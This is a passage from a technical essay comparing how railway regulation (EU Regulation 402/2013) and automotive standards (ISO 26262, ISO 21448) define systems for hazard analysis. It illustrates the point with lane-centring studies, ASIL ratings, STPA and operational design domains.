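A company might also try to avoid the process by dividing one significant change into several small ones. The Office of Rail and Road states that the regulation does not permit this, and the additionality criterion makes it difficult. When a company proposes a change, it must also consider earlier changes and, if necessary, judge them all together. In Britain, it considers changes made since it last applied the process or since 23 May 2013, whichever is later. If the infrastructure manager had replaced the crossing's barriers in one year and its controller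 in the next, it would have to consider both when it proposed the radar.

Additionality applies only to changes to the system under assessment, so it too depends on the boundary. Suppose the company fits radars to 40 crossings, one at a time, and defines each crossing as a separate system. Each project would have few earlier changes to take into account, and by the tenth the radar would no longer be new to the company. If the company instead defined the system as the protection of crossings on the whole line, it would have to consider the projects together. The ban on splitting supports the second approach, but somebody has to recognise the 40 projects as one change.

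### Revising the definition

The system definition continues to change after hazard analysis starts. The European Commission describes risk assessment as iterative, and the safety requirements that come out of the analysis are added to the sixth of the definition's seven points.

If the analysts find that the radar could miss a small child lying on the road, they might require a second sensor, a laser scanner mounted close to the ground. The team then adds the requirement, the scanner and its interface with the controller to the system definition. The scanner introduces new problems, such as dirt on its lens, and the system now needs a rule for when the two sensors disagree. The analysts therefore have to re-examine the revised system. They can stop once the company has shown that the system meets all the safety requirements and there are no further reasonably foreseeable hazards to consider.

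Definitions also change for reasons unrelated to hazards. The British guidance mentions changes in scope or in what the client wants, a more detailed design, and proposals from contractors and suppliers. For example, a contractor who offers a cheaper radar halfway through the project is proposing a new system definition. Any of these changes may require the proposer to repeat part or all of the process and discuss the implications with the assessment body.

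The railway regulation defines a "system" as any part of the railway that undergoes a technical, operational or organisational change, so the proposer has to describe an existing system and what will be different about it. ISO 26262 handles modifications separately, with an impact analysis, and a carmaker can define a new steering system without reference to an old one.

### The state of the regulation in late 2026

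Neither the EU nor Britain appears to have published a new version of Regulation 402/2013 by early December 2026. The European Union Agency for Railways still presents it as the method for assessing changes, and the EU last amended its text in 2015.

A revision of the regulation is in preparation. Michiels and Spanhoff report that the railway sector still struggles to apply the standards behind it, despite 20 years of EU legislation meant to move the sector from following rules to managing risk. They want clearer text and better training, with examples in railway experts' own languages, but do not propose changing the process in Annex I, which contains the seven points. More ambitiously, they suggest applying the method to everyday operations as well as to changes. It might then cover the supermarket beside the crossing, which increases risk without any change to the railway.

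The agency needs a mandate from the European Commission before it can draft a revision. Transportstyrelsen's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), a Swedish government agency's account of an EU committee meeting, records that the Commission presented a draft mandate on 24 June 2026 and hoped for a vote that day. The draft covers all the EU's common safety methods for railways. One of its aims is to clarify who is responsible for safety when a company outsources safety-related work, which could affect what proposers have to write about their suppliers.

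In Britain, the committee responsible for RSSB's industry guidance note, *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), decided in March 2026 to review it again near the end of the year, after an updated regulation is released. The Office of Rail and Road's *Impact of ROGS* reports that a 2025 review found Britain's railway safety rules to be working well. The regulator plans to publish new guidance by the end of 2026, including on how existing duties apply to digital technology and AI.

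### People, organisations and technical systems

A railway system can include the people who operate it, and a change to it need not involve equipment. The Office of Rail and Road gives the example of a company that replaces a large number of detailed standards with a few principles and relies on trained staff to apply them. That change could be significant, and the proposer would then have to define the affected part of the organisation as a system, with its functions, boundary and interfaces. ISO 26262 has no equivalent requirement, because an item does not include people or parts of an organisation.

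The regulation also defines a narrower term, "technical system", which is closer to an item. It means a product or assembly of products, together with its design and supporting documents. Engineers consider how its interfaces suit human behaviour, but the European Commission excludes operators, their actions and the maintenance process from the definition.

The narrower term matters because the regulation sets numerical targets for the electronic functions of technical systems. If a function's failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the function fails no more than 10⁻⁷ times per operating hour, or about once in 1,100 years of continuous operation. For an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, the limit is 10⁻⁹. The company must also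 control systematic faults, such as design errors, and record the conditions for using the equipment safely.

The crossing's controller could meet such a target, but the figure would not cover the signaller who takes over when the radar fails, or the technician who leaves the radar pointing slightly the wrong way. A team that defined only the technical system could therefore report a very good figure while leaving both people out of the analysis. The regulation limits this problem by separately requiring the proposer to cover integration into the whole railway, however the proposer has defined the system.

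The regulation also defines a hazard as "a condition that could lead to an accident", with no mention of malfunction. If the barriers come down on time and trap someone who walks slowly, that is a hazard of the crossing even though every part has worked as designed. ISO 21448 would cover the equivalent case in a car.

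## How hazards are derived from the definition

Under ISO 26262, analysts look for hazards by asking how each function in the item definition could go wrong. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) notes that companies normally keep the results confidential. However, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for NHTSA, sets out each step for a generic lane-centring system. Its analysis dates from 2015 and 2016, so it uses the 2011 edition of the standard.

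The boundary in the analysts' description includes the lane sensors, the control module, the driver's switches and displays, and the sensors that check whether the driver is paying attention. The steering and brakes are outside it, and the analysts assume that they work.

### Guidewords and malfunctions

Becker and colleagues used this description to list 24 functions, such as switching on when the driver asks, detecting the left-hand lane marking and working out where the car is in its lane. They then carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), applying a fixed set of seven guidewords to each function. The table gives the results for one function, which calculates the turn needed to bring the car back to its path.

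| Guideword | Malfunction | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | The module does not calculate a turn | Too little steering |
| More than intended | It calculates too large a turn | Too much steering |
| Less than intended | It calculates too small a turn | Too little steering |
| Intermittent | It calculates the turn only some of the time | Either |
| Incorrect direction | It calculates a turn to the wrong side | Too much steering |
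| Not requested | It calculates a turn when the car is already on its path | Too much steering |
| Locked function | It calculates the same turn wherever the car is | Either |

A locked calculation can cause either hazard because a turn that suits a gentle bend is too little for a sharp one and too much for a straight road.

Applying seven guidewords to 24 functions would give 168 malfunctions if every pair produced exactly one, but the analysts found 153. Some pairs make no sense; stored data, for example, cannot go in the wrong direction. Others have two meanings. For the sensors that detect the road, "more than intended" could mean checking the road too often, which is harmless, or giving a sensor's report too much weight, which could take the car out of its lane.

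Of the 153 malfunctions, 113 lead to one or more of five hazards at the level of the whole vehicle:

- The system steers too little, and the car drifts out of its lane or off the road.
- The system steers too much, and drives the car out of its lane or off the road.
- The system switches off unexpectedly, without warning the driver.
- The driver and the system hand over control badly, for example because the driver has too little time to take over.
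- The system interferes with other vehicle systems, for example by failing to carry out their steering requests.

In a footnote to the count of 153, Becker and colleagues repeat the point from the power steering study that "identification of malfunctions is dependent on the item definition" and on judgement. The separate volume of appendices, NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), shows the effect of judgement. It lists a handover hazard if the system does not switch off when the driver tells it to, but no hazard if the system is "stuck in activated mode", although a driver trying to switch it off would hardly notice the difference.

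### What happens when functions are missing

The appendices list the hazards for every malfunction, so a reader can delete functions from the definition and see which hazards remain. Becker and colleagues mark four functions as absent from some designs: detecting other vehicles, detecting road signs, detecting roadside references such as guardrails, and determining the type of road. The table shows the effect of deleting these four, and of three other deletions.

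| Functions deleted | Malfunctions lost | Hazardous malfunctions lost | Vehicle-level hazards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles, signs, roadside references and road type | 27 | 25 | None |
| Monitoring the driver's engagement, and switching off if it is inadequate | 12 | 7 | None |
| All five functions for the driver's controls, engagement and warnings | 28 | 18 | Bad handover of control |
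| Communicating with other vehicle systems | 6 | 4 | Interference with other systems |

Deleting the four optional functions leaves 126 malfunctions, 88 of them hazardous, but all five hazards remain. Each of the 25 deleted malfunctions leads to too much steering, too little, or both. The analysts would have found those hazards anyway from the calculation in the first table.

Despite this gap, the analysts still write a safety goal for each hazard, such as preventing excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane, and the goal applies whatever the cause. But they miss some of the causes, such as a reversed camera image of a road sign, which makes an arrow point the wrong way. Engineers who had never considered this malfunction would be less likely to test for it.

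Deleting the two driver-engagement functions also leaves all five hazards in place. A bad handover is still a hazard because the system might switch on without the driver's knowledge, or stay on when the driver tries to switch it off. But the analysis no longer includes one of the more plausible causes, a faulty sensor that reports an inattentive driver as attentive. A gap in detail can therefore be serious even when no hazard is lost.

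Deleting all five driver functions from the definition removes the handover hazard entirely. Without that hazard there is no safety goal from which engineers can derive requirements for a safe handover. Deleting just one of the 24 functions, communication with other vehicle systems, would remove the interference hazard, because no other function leads to it, even though this function has only four hazardous malfunctions.

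A long list of malfunctions is therefore weak evidence that a definition is complete. A reviewer would do better to look for missing categories, such as the people who use the system or other systems that send it requests.

Becker and colleagues note that the driver functions may not apply to a car designed to run entirely without a driver, and that the handover hazard may not apply to some highly automated cars. Deleting these functions from the definition is correct only if no one will ever have to take the wheel. Analysts cannot detect a wrong deletion through the HAZOP, because they apply the guidewords only to the functions listed in the definition.

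Deleting rows from a table is a simplification, because a real system that ignored guardrails might depend more on lane markings, which would make the remaining malfunctions matter more. But definitions do have such gaps. Stolte and colleagues extracted the functions of an unmanned roadworks vehicle by hand from a definition written in ordinary language, with some tables and figures. They needed several rounds because the definition omitted some functions and gave contradictory descriptions of others. For more complicated systems, they recommend semi-formal or formal notation, which should expose contradictions but would not necessarily reveal a function nobody had thought of.

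### Severity, exposure and controllability

Next, analysts rate each hazard in the situations where it could occur. Becker and colleagues described these situations by four speed ranges, six types of road, whether the driver is manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians are present. They used 48 of the 96 possible combinations, leaving out unrealistic ones such as very high speed on a local road.

For each situation, ISO 26262 requires analysts to estimate how badly people could be hurt (severity), how often the situation arises (exposure) and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability).

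| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal ones | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
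| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The standard has a table that converts the three classes into an ASIL. If none of them is zero, adding them up gives the same answer:

S + E + C = 10 → ASIL D; 9 → C; 8 → B; 7 → A; 6 or less → QM

QM stands for quality management and means that the hazard needs no ASIL. A deadly hazard can be graded QM if the situation is rare enough or people can easily control the hazard. A hazard's overall grade is the highest it receives in any situation.

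Suppose a lane-centring system drifts out of its lane on a motorway while the driver is not paying attention. NHTSA gives these ratings for two speed ranges:

- At 40 to 100 km/h: S3 + E4 + C3 = 10, so ASIL D.
- Below 40 km/h: S1 + E4 + C3 = 8, so ASIL B.

If the item definition restricts the system to motorway queues moving at less than 40 km/h, the grade for this hazard falls from D to B, even though the sensors and software may be the same. The lower grade also depends on the restriction to motorways, because on a local road the car could hit a pedestrian even below 40 km/h, which makes the severity S3 and the grade D again.

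The hazard rating depends on the assumed driver as well as the road. For a partly automated car that controls both steering and speed, Becker and colleagues rated the hazards for a design that keeps the driver engaged and for one that does not. With an engaged driver, drifting out of the lane is simply controllable, so the sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 and the grade is B. With a disengaged driver, the grade is D. They added the disengaged case because drivers had reportedly misused such systems despite warnings in the owner's manual. One study they cite found that a disengaged driver takes about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others suggest that the driver's attention takes about 10 seconds to return to the road. At 100 km/h, the car would travel about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and 278 metres in 10 seconds.

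Simply writing "the driver supervises" in the item definition would therefore lower the grade of this hazard by two steps, although it is hard to ensure that the driver does so. The assumption also affects equipment outside the item. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* points out that when no driver monitors the car, its existing parts inherit requirements with higher ASILs than their designers had planned for.

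The definition of the roadworks vehicle changed during the analysis. The vehicle drives unmanned along the hard shoulder of a German motorway, following the vehicle doing the work. Stolte and colleagues originally meant it to use the motorway's right-hand lane as well, so that it could go round obstacles. The project lacked the resources for this, so they restricted it to the hard shoulder and to acceleration and deceleration lanes, at 10 km/h with a tolerance of 2 km/h.

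The team judged that the people involved could generally avoid a collision at that speed, so it gave detecting and stopping for obstacles only a QM rating. This seems reasonable for a worker who sees the vehicle coming, but less so for someone lying injured on the hard shoulder, so the rating depends on who is assumed to be there as well as on the speed.

### What STPA added

Becker and colleagues also used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts with the losses the analysts want to prevent, in this study a crash. The analysts list hazards that could lead to the loss, draw a diagram of what controls what, and identify the commands and other actions each controller can take. They then look for circumstances in which taking or not taking one of these actions would be unsafe.

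The study considered six control actions. The control module can request a change in the car's position, switch the system on, or switch it off. The driver can press a switch to turn the system on, press a switch to turn it off, or resume steering. For each action, the analysts asked what would happen if it did not occur, occurred in the wrong circumstances, lasted too long or not long enough, was too strong or too weak, came too early or too late, or was executed incorrectly. They found 48 unsafe control actions, each of which led to at least one hazard.

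STPA produced the same hazards as the HAZOP, with slightly different wording, plus one in which neither the driver nor the car is steering. The analysts treated this as part of the handover hazard, so the final list still had five entries. STPA made the situation stand out because its diagram included the driver as a controller. "Resume steering" was not among the system's 24 functions because it is the driver's action.

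One of the unsafe control actions is the system switching off when the driver is not engaged. But the definition assumes that the system is designed to do this in cars where the driver is supposed to supervise. The HAZOP results in NHTSA's appendices also list this behaviour as a malfunction, although the designers intended it. In the same results, staying on while correctly alerting the driver is rated as not hazardous. Together, these entries suggest that the designers should reconsider the intended behaviour, and perhaps have the system slow the car down before it stops steering.

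STPA can also compensate for some gaps in the list of functions. The analysts found the interference hazard with STPA because the circumstances they considered for each steering command included requests from other vehicle systems. They would probably still have found it if they had forgotten the function "communicate with other vehicle systems" but kept those systems in the diagram. If the systems had been missing from the diagram too, neither method would have helped much.

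STPA needs a boundary for the same reason. Its first step includes drawing the control diagram and identifying the system's boundary and interfaces. When the analysts later used STPA to look for causes, they considered whether a message from a traffic-jam assistant could be corrupted on its way to the lane-centring module, but not why the assistant might send the wrong message, because the assistant was outside the boundary.

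The search for causes also relied on the definition's description of the surroundings. The analysts identified 1,005 causal factors. Of these, 312 were external disturbances, such as vibration, moisture and manufacturing defects, and 289 were harmful interactions with other parts of the car, such as heat from a neighbouring component. Together these make up about 60% of the total, while software errors account for 29 factors. The counts don't measure how likely each cause is, and a single software error could matter more than many moisture-related causes. Still, a definition that covered the software in detail but left out where the module sits in the car would have given the analysts a poor starting point.

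### Causes and hazards at different levels of a railway

For railways, the Office of Rail and Road says that most of the hazards that need analysis will be at the boundary between the system and its environment. A fault inside a system cannot hurt anyone until it has an effect outside it. If water gets into the radar at the automated level crossing described earlier, the danger begins when the radar signals that the crossing is empty while someone is still on it.

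The radar's manufacturer treats that false report as a hazard because it occurs at the radar's boundary. For the team responsible for the whole crossing, the radar is one element of the system, so the false report is a cause of a hazard at the level of the crossing.

| System under consideration | Cause | Hazard at its boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Water in the housing weakens the signal | The radar reports an empty crossing when someone is on it |
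| Level crossing | The radar's false report | The crossing sends "crossing clear" when someone is on it |
| Railway | The crossing's false message | A train has permission to enter an occupied crossing |

The accident, a train hitting the person, comes after all three hazards. It may not happen if the person gets clear or the driver stops in time. The regulator calls the causes of a hazardous event "precursors", which include component and subsystem failures, human errors and operational conditions.

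Each level also has information that the others lack. Say the manufacturer knows that the radar misses a person once in every 10,000 times that someone is there, but does not know how often that happens at this crossing. The crossing team knows that the barriers close 100 times a day and believes that someone is still between them on one closure in 5,000. That is about 7.3 times a year, so the team would expect a false "clear" this often:

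7.3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00073 per year, or about once in 1,370 years

If the team has underestimated how schoolchildren behave, and someone is on the crossing during one closure in 500, the calculated frequency becomes once in 137 years with the same radar. The mistake is in the crossing's system definition, so the manufacturer could not have found it by studying the radar more carefully.

Hazards in ISO 26262 always concern the whole vehicle, so the standard does not repeat the analysis at each level in this way. In the lane-centring study, for example, calculating too large a turn is a malfunction, and the hazard is the car leaving its lane. Because hazards are defined at the vehicle level, the maker of a safety element out of context has to assume an item for it.

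The railway process also differs in how far analysts need to break a hazard down. They can stop when they have shown that one of three methods controls it:

- **Codes of practice:** applying a recognised standard that deals with the hazard.
- **Reference systems:** showing that the system meets the same safety requirements as a similar one with an acceptable record.
- **Explicit risk estimation:** working out how often the hazard could cause harm and how serious the harm would be.

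A reference system must have functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings similar to those of the system being assessed, so the proposer is in effect comparing two system definitions. If the infrastructure manager cited a radar crossing on a quiet farm track as its reference, the comparison would fail because that crossing has no school nearby.

The proposer can also set aside hazards with negligible risk. The regulator's examples are a meteorite impact, which is extremely unlikely, and a paper cut, which is trivial. It does not expect proposers to set aside many hazards this way.

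### Analysing a system with or without its safeguards

When carmakers rate a hazard, they disregard the item's own safety mechanisms. Becker and colleagues left redundant sensors and similar measures out of the hazard analysis. They considered them only in the functional safety concept, the later step in which engineers turn safety goals into requirements for particular elements.

The analysis leaves out safety mechanisms that the finished car will have, because the ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop them. In some cars, the steering limits the force that lane centring can apply, for instance to 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower it. If the analysts took this limit into account, steering too much would become simply controllable, and the sum would fall from 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 to 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. The hazard would then be ASIL B, so engineers could build the limit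 itself to ASIL B, even though the limit would be the only reason the hazard was not ASIL D. The study avoids this circular reasoning by defining the hazard of too much steering without any limit on the force.

Stolte and colleagues first assigned ASIL D to the roadworks vehicle's sensors, control logic and actuators for the goal of not crossing the hard shoulder's markings. They then added a separate goal of not steering beyond a specified angle. With the angle limited, the vehicle would enter the motorway lane more slowly, giving other drivers more time to react. The original goal fell to ASIL B, but the new goal took on ASIL D. This moved the strict requirement to a simpler function, which is probably easier to build well than software that has to recognise lane markings in all weathers.

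It can be difficult to decide which functions are safety mechanisms. Becker and colleagues exclude alerting the driver, providing diagnostics, and detecting and mitigating faults from the scope of the hazard analysis. They still list these three functions "for completeness" and include them in the totals, which would otherwise be 133 malfunctions, 107 of them hazardous. The appendices also describe detecting a failed sensor as a safety mechanism, but the main report does not. Calculating a limit on the steering request stays in the analysis as an ordinary function, although it could easily count as a safeguard.

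Analysts generally assume, however, that systems outside the item work. In another footnote, Becker and colleagues explain that an unintended sideways movement may receive a lower ASIL when the brakes cause it than when the steering does, because the driver can correct the car with working steering in the first case but may have only the brakes in the second. The same movement can therefore have different ASILs depending on where the item's boundary is. A team that put a safeguard outside the boundary could count on it in the rating, so a reviewer should check whether another team has agreed to provide it and to develop it rigorously enough.

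A railway system definition, by contrast, must list the existing safety measures, because the proposer is assessing a change to a railway already running. In the procedure the Office of Rail and Road describes for explicit risk estimation, analysts identify the controls already in place before they estimate how often a hazardous event will occur. They then decide what else the railway needs.

At the crossing, the risk estimate can therefore take account of the warning lights and the speed limit for trains, which makes it more realistic than an estimate that leaves them out. But it is valid only while the lights work and the trains keep to the limit, so the company has to maintain both for as long as it relies on the result.

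## Hazards that a vehicle item definition leaves out

Before looking for hazards in lane centring, Becker and colleagues listed what they would not examine:

- hazards that do not come directly from malfunctioning electronics, such as fire
- failures to perceive the road correctly when the electronics are sound, for example in poor light
- failures in other vehicle systems, such as a traffic-jam assistant, that send lane centring a wrong request
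- failures in the steering, brakes or other systems that carry out lane centring's own requests
- failures due to improper maintenance, such as a wrong part or a missed inspection

Fire and misread lane markings are on the list because their cause is not a malfunction. Wrong requests and steering failures are there because they begin in a neighbouring item. Maintenance is harder to place, since a wrong part could easily make the electronics malfunction, so leaving it out looks like the analysts' own choice. The list does not restrict the roads or weather in which the car may drive, but definitions of more automated systems usually do, and those limits also exclude hazards.

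The analysts also made seven assumptions and noted what would follow if each one proved false. Some would require only small changes. For instance, if the speed signal came from somewhere other than the brake controller, the requirements for that signal would move to the new source. Others would invalidate much of the analysis. The analysts assumed that lane centring has the same basic architecture at every level of automation, and a highly automated car with a different architecture might need a completely separate analysis.

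### Hazards without a malfunction

Suppose a camera misses a faded lane marking and the car drifts into the next lane. ISO 26262 covers this hazard if a broken wire in the camera caused it, but ISO 21448 applies if the camera works as intended and cannot distinguish worn paint from pale concrete.

ISO (2022) adapts the definition of a hazard from ISO 26262, replacing "malfunctioning" behaviour of the item with "hazardous" behaviour at the vehicle level. In that standard's terms, the worn paint is a triggering condition, and the camera's inability to detect it is a functional insufficiency. Together they make the car drift, but someone gets hurt only if there is also something to hit and nobody corrects the steering in time.

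A functional insufficiency can be a technical limit, like the camera's, or a gap in the specification. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification, so the car cannot respond to it properly. Under ISO 21448, an incomplete specification can therefore itself cause a hazard. ISO 26262, by contrast, assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from that function.

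ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep when they should be supervising, but excludes deliberate abuse and cyberattacks. ISO's catalogue page for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) already marks this edition for revision.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applied a 2019 forerunner of the standard to a "highway chauffeur", a system that drives the car on motorways. The system is at Level 3 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The driver can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the car signals. The 2019 document covered only Levels 1 and 2, where the driver watches the road throughout, so this use was outside its official scope. The 2022 edition covers Levels 1 to 5.

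The team first had to describe the system in more detail than an item definition requires. Engineers can define an item under ISO 26262 without choosing its technology, but they cannot work out what will cause a sensor to give wrong readings without knowing whether it is a camera or a radar. The team therefore specified cameras, radar, satellite positioning and maps, and nine types of algorithm.

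Using STPA, the team found four hazards. The car could leave its lane or the road, change lanes into an occupied space, stop partway through a lane change, or interfere with a more important safety system such as emergency braking. To find causes, they began with the known limits of each sensor and algorithm. They then went through 210 road, weather and traffic conditions, drawn partly from US records of fatal crashes, and asked which could lead to one of the hazards.

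This produced 59 triggering events due to system limits and 22 due to foreseeable misuse. The table lists some of the 59.

| Part of the system | Events found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 10 | Lane markings have too little contrast with the road |
| Radar | 6 | A film of water on the antenna weakens the signal |
| Satellite positioning and maps | 4 | The map is out of date and has the wrong lanes |
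| Algorithm that finds the lane | 7 | It takes skid marks for lane markings |
| Algorithm that tracks other vehicles | 9 | It follows a car ahead that is swerving |

The camera example is the faded line from the start of this discussion. The last example arises because a car that cannot find the lane markings may follow the vehicle in front. One of the team's 126 suggested countermeasures was to check that vehicle's path against roadside landmarks.

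The risk assessment was simpler than in ISO 26262. The team kept any hazard that could injure someone and that people could not easily avoid, however rare the situation, and assigned no ASILs. They did no simulation or road testing. The counts cover only what experienced engineers could think of, so they don't measure how often a car would meet each event. Becker and colleagues describe the lists as examples that do not replace the analysis of a real system.

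A safety measure from the ISO 26262 analysis can become a limitation in the ISO 21448 analysis. For example, the cap on steering force that lets a driver overpower lane centring may prevent the car from following tight bends on its own. Analysts using ISO 21448 then have to treat the cap as one of the system's limits.

### Faults in neighbouring items

The lane-centring study assumes that the steering and brakes work, but separate reports from the same research programme analyse faults in power steering, steer-by-wire and hydraulic brakes, including a faulty steering motor. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) brought the reports together in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* and found that the reports' assumptions did not always match. For the steering and brakes, the analysts had assumed an attentive driver who could respond to any malfunction, but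 a highly automated car may not have one.

Suppose the power steering motor in a Level 3 car develops a fault on a motorway. The steering controller detects the fault and switches the motor off, which is safe if the driver has both hands on the wheel. Without the motor, lane centring can alert the driver but cannot steer while the driver puts down a book and looks up. The car could leave the road even if the hazard analyses for power steering and lane centring were each correct on their own assumptions.

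Brewer and colleagues point out that if lane centring has to keep working after a fault, so do the systems that carry out its commands. A carmaker could fit steering that survives any single electronic fault, or use the brakes as a backup, since braking the wheels on one side turns the car. The backup is useful only if no single fault can disable both systems, and checking that requires analysing the steering and brakes together.

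Combining the existing hazard lists would not be enough, because the same words can mean different things on either side of a boundary. Any uncommanded sideways movement is unintended for the steering, but for lane centring the car can wander a little within its lane without creating a hazard.

Brewer and colleagues make vehicle designers responsible for examining these interactions, and warn that this work must not "fall through the cracks". This makes sense because the carmaker is most likely to have all the item definitions. Their project produced an assessment of each system and a synthesis, but no hazard analysis of the complete car.

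A similar gap can exist between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Suppose a car normally uses its camera to find the lane markings but can use radar to follow a guardrail instead. Analysts studying snow might accept that it hides the markings because the radar still works, while analysts studying faults might accept that the radar can fail because the camera can still see the markings. Both could then miss the case where the radar fails in snow, which leaves the car unable to follow either the markings or the guardrail.

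ISO 21448 does not prevent a team from studying this combination, and a note in ISO's definitions allows the description of a scene to include failed parts. But the standard's scope excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, so somebody has to decide to study the combination. In the 2020 study, Becker and colleagues suggest running one STPA for both standards, then assigning causes that involve faults to ISO 26262 and the rest to ISO 21448. That should reveal more combinations than two separate analyses, as long as the team does not separate them again when it assigns the causes.

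Combinations that involve no fault fall clearly under ISO 21448. ISO's example is a car that plans a wrong path while its driver is inattentive and the camera meant to detect inattention misses it. *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, by Rau, Becker and Brewer, describes a car that drifts out of its lane because snow has covered the lane markings and stuck to the radar, so it can detect neither the lane nor the guardrail. Two kinds of sensor give less protection than they seem to if the same weather can make both ineffective.

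### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated function is designed to work, which can include places, times, weather and the car's speed. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", so the domain is what the developer has written down, which may not match what the car can handle.

The highway chauffeur in the 2020 study works at up to 80 mph (about 130 km/h) on divided motorways with clear lane markings. It does not handle entry ramps, exit ramps or junctions. Systems of this type may also be unable to handle toll plazas, tunnels, roadworks or extreme weather.

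These limits simplify the hazard analysis considerably. The team excluded 14 of 31 lasting characteristics of roads and their users, including undivided roads, gravel surfaces and pedestrian crossings. The analysis no longer covered collisions with parked cars. It also left out most head-on collisions, because oncoming traffic uses a separate carriageway. One type of head-on collision remained because the team had included reversible lanes, which carry traffic in different directions at different times. If the team had forgotten about these lanes, that collision would probably have been left out without anyone deciding to exclude it.

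The 14 characteristics also included special regional and state traffic laws, which still apply on a motorway. The car may therefore encounter conditions that are missing from the study's analysis.

Restricting the domain is a legitimate way to reduce risk, and ISO 21448 includes functional restrictions among its measures. If engineers cannot make a camera work in fog, they can specify that the system must not operate in fog, but fog can form while the car is moving.

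At Level 3, the car must then prompt the driver to take over. Becker and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 15 seconds for the takeover. During that time, the car has to keep driving itself in conditions outside its domain. If the driver ignores a series of increasingly urgent alerts, the car may stop in the emergency lane. ISO uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a state like this, which reduces the risk when the car cannot complete its trip.

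Excluding fog from the system's domain therefore replaces the hazard of driving in fog with the hazard of leaving that domain unsafely. One of the team's five safety goals addresses this by requiring the system to give the driver enough warning before it switches off or leaves its domain, but the team did not specify how many seconds of warning are enough.

Some exits from the domain are easy to predict, such as the end of a motorway that the map shows two kilometres ahead, but a sudden snow shower gives much less notice. Brewer and colleagues mention a magazine test of several luxury cars in which lane control switched itself off at least once a mile on average. Those cars are old now, and not every disengagement would have been an exit from a domain, but it would still be unwise for analysts to treat handing control back to the driver as a rare event.

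The driver may also switch the system on in the wrong place. ISO counts this as foreseeable misuse whether or not the car can check its location, so it belongs in the analysis. The choice of route matters too, because it determines where the car will reach the edge of its domain. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Motorway chauffeur systems (MCS) — Part 2* (2026), a standard for optional lane changes by Level 3 systems, leaves route selection out of its scope, so a carmaker that uses it has to cover the route in another definition.

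### Describing an open road

Nobody can describe an open road completely, which is a more basic objection to the operational design domain. Even if each of the 210 conditions in the 2020 study could only be present or absent, there would be 2²¹⁰ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶³. Many are impossible, but even a tiny fraction of the total would be too many to examine, and the team expected the list of conditions to grow.

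Engineers can define a vehicle's operating domain without describing every situation in it. "Divided motorway, dry, below 130 km/h" covers an enormous number of situations, and some of them are dangerous. For example, glare can overwhelm the camera while the car is on a motorway in good weather, well within its domain.

ISO 21448 allows for this. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard sorts the scenarios within a domain by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers change the system or restrict its use to address known hazardous scenarios, and use analysis, simulation and road tests to look for unknown ones. The experts the 2020 team interviewed agreed that developers were unlikely ever to find them all. The domain is still useful even though the objection is right about completeness,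 but developers have to keep looking for hazards inside it after writing it down.

Another approach is to derive the domain from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that experts can often give the range of each condition but struggle to describe how conditions affect each other, such as how the weather changes an aircraft's landing speed. Their method represents each recorded situation as a point, with one dimension for each condition. Every recorded point gives a new situation, x, a score between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. The method then combines the scores from all N points:

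α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give almost nothing, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new situation is inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold. Developers can choose the threshold so that it wrongly rejects no more than, say, 10% of situations like those in the recordings. They can also supply examples that must stay outside, and the method reduces the influence of nearby points until those examples score low enough.

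Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct domain they already knew. More than 99% of the situations it accepted were inside the domain. But with the threshold set for 10% rejection, it accepted only 59% of the valid test situations for vertical avoidance and 46% for horizontal avoidance, because the data did not cover large parts of the domain.

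Another test measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from a deliberately excluded region. The convex hull, a simpler method that draws an outer envelope around all the data, accepted 55% of the test points there. The new method accepted 4%, or about 0.6% after it was given examples from the region.

These results show that the method is good at finding where data exist, but not that a system is safe there. The method would put a junction with frequent near misses inside the domain if the data included it, and would leave out a safe road that nobody had recorded. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the method to support experts, not replace them. Somebody also has to choose which conditions to record. If the data did not include whether a lane was reversible, the method could not show that this mattered.

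### Does a narrow definition hide hazards?

The case against narrow definitions runs as follows:

1. Analysts look for hazards mainly in the item as its definition describes it.
2. A developer can narrow the definition by cause, by neighbouring item or by operating condition.
3. Whatever the developer leaves out can still injure people, alone or in combination with the item.
4. Nothing guarantees that another analysis will cover it.
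5. Therefore, a thorough analysis of a narrow item can miss serious hazards of the car.

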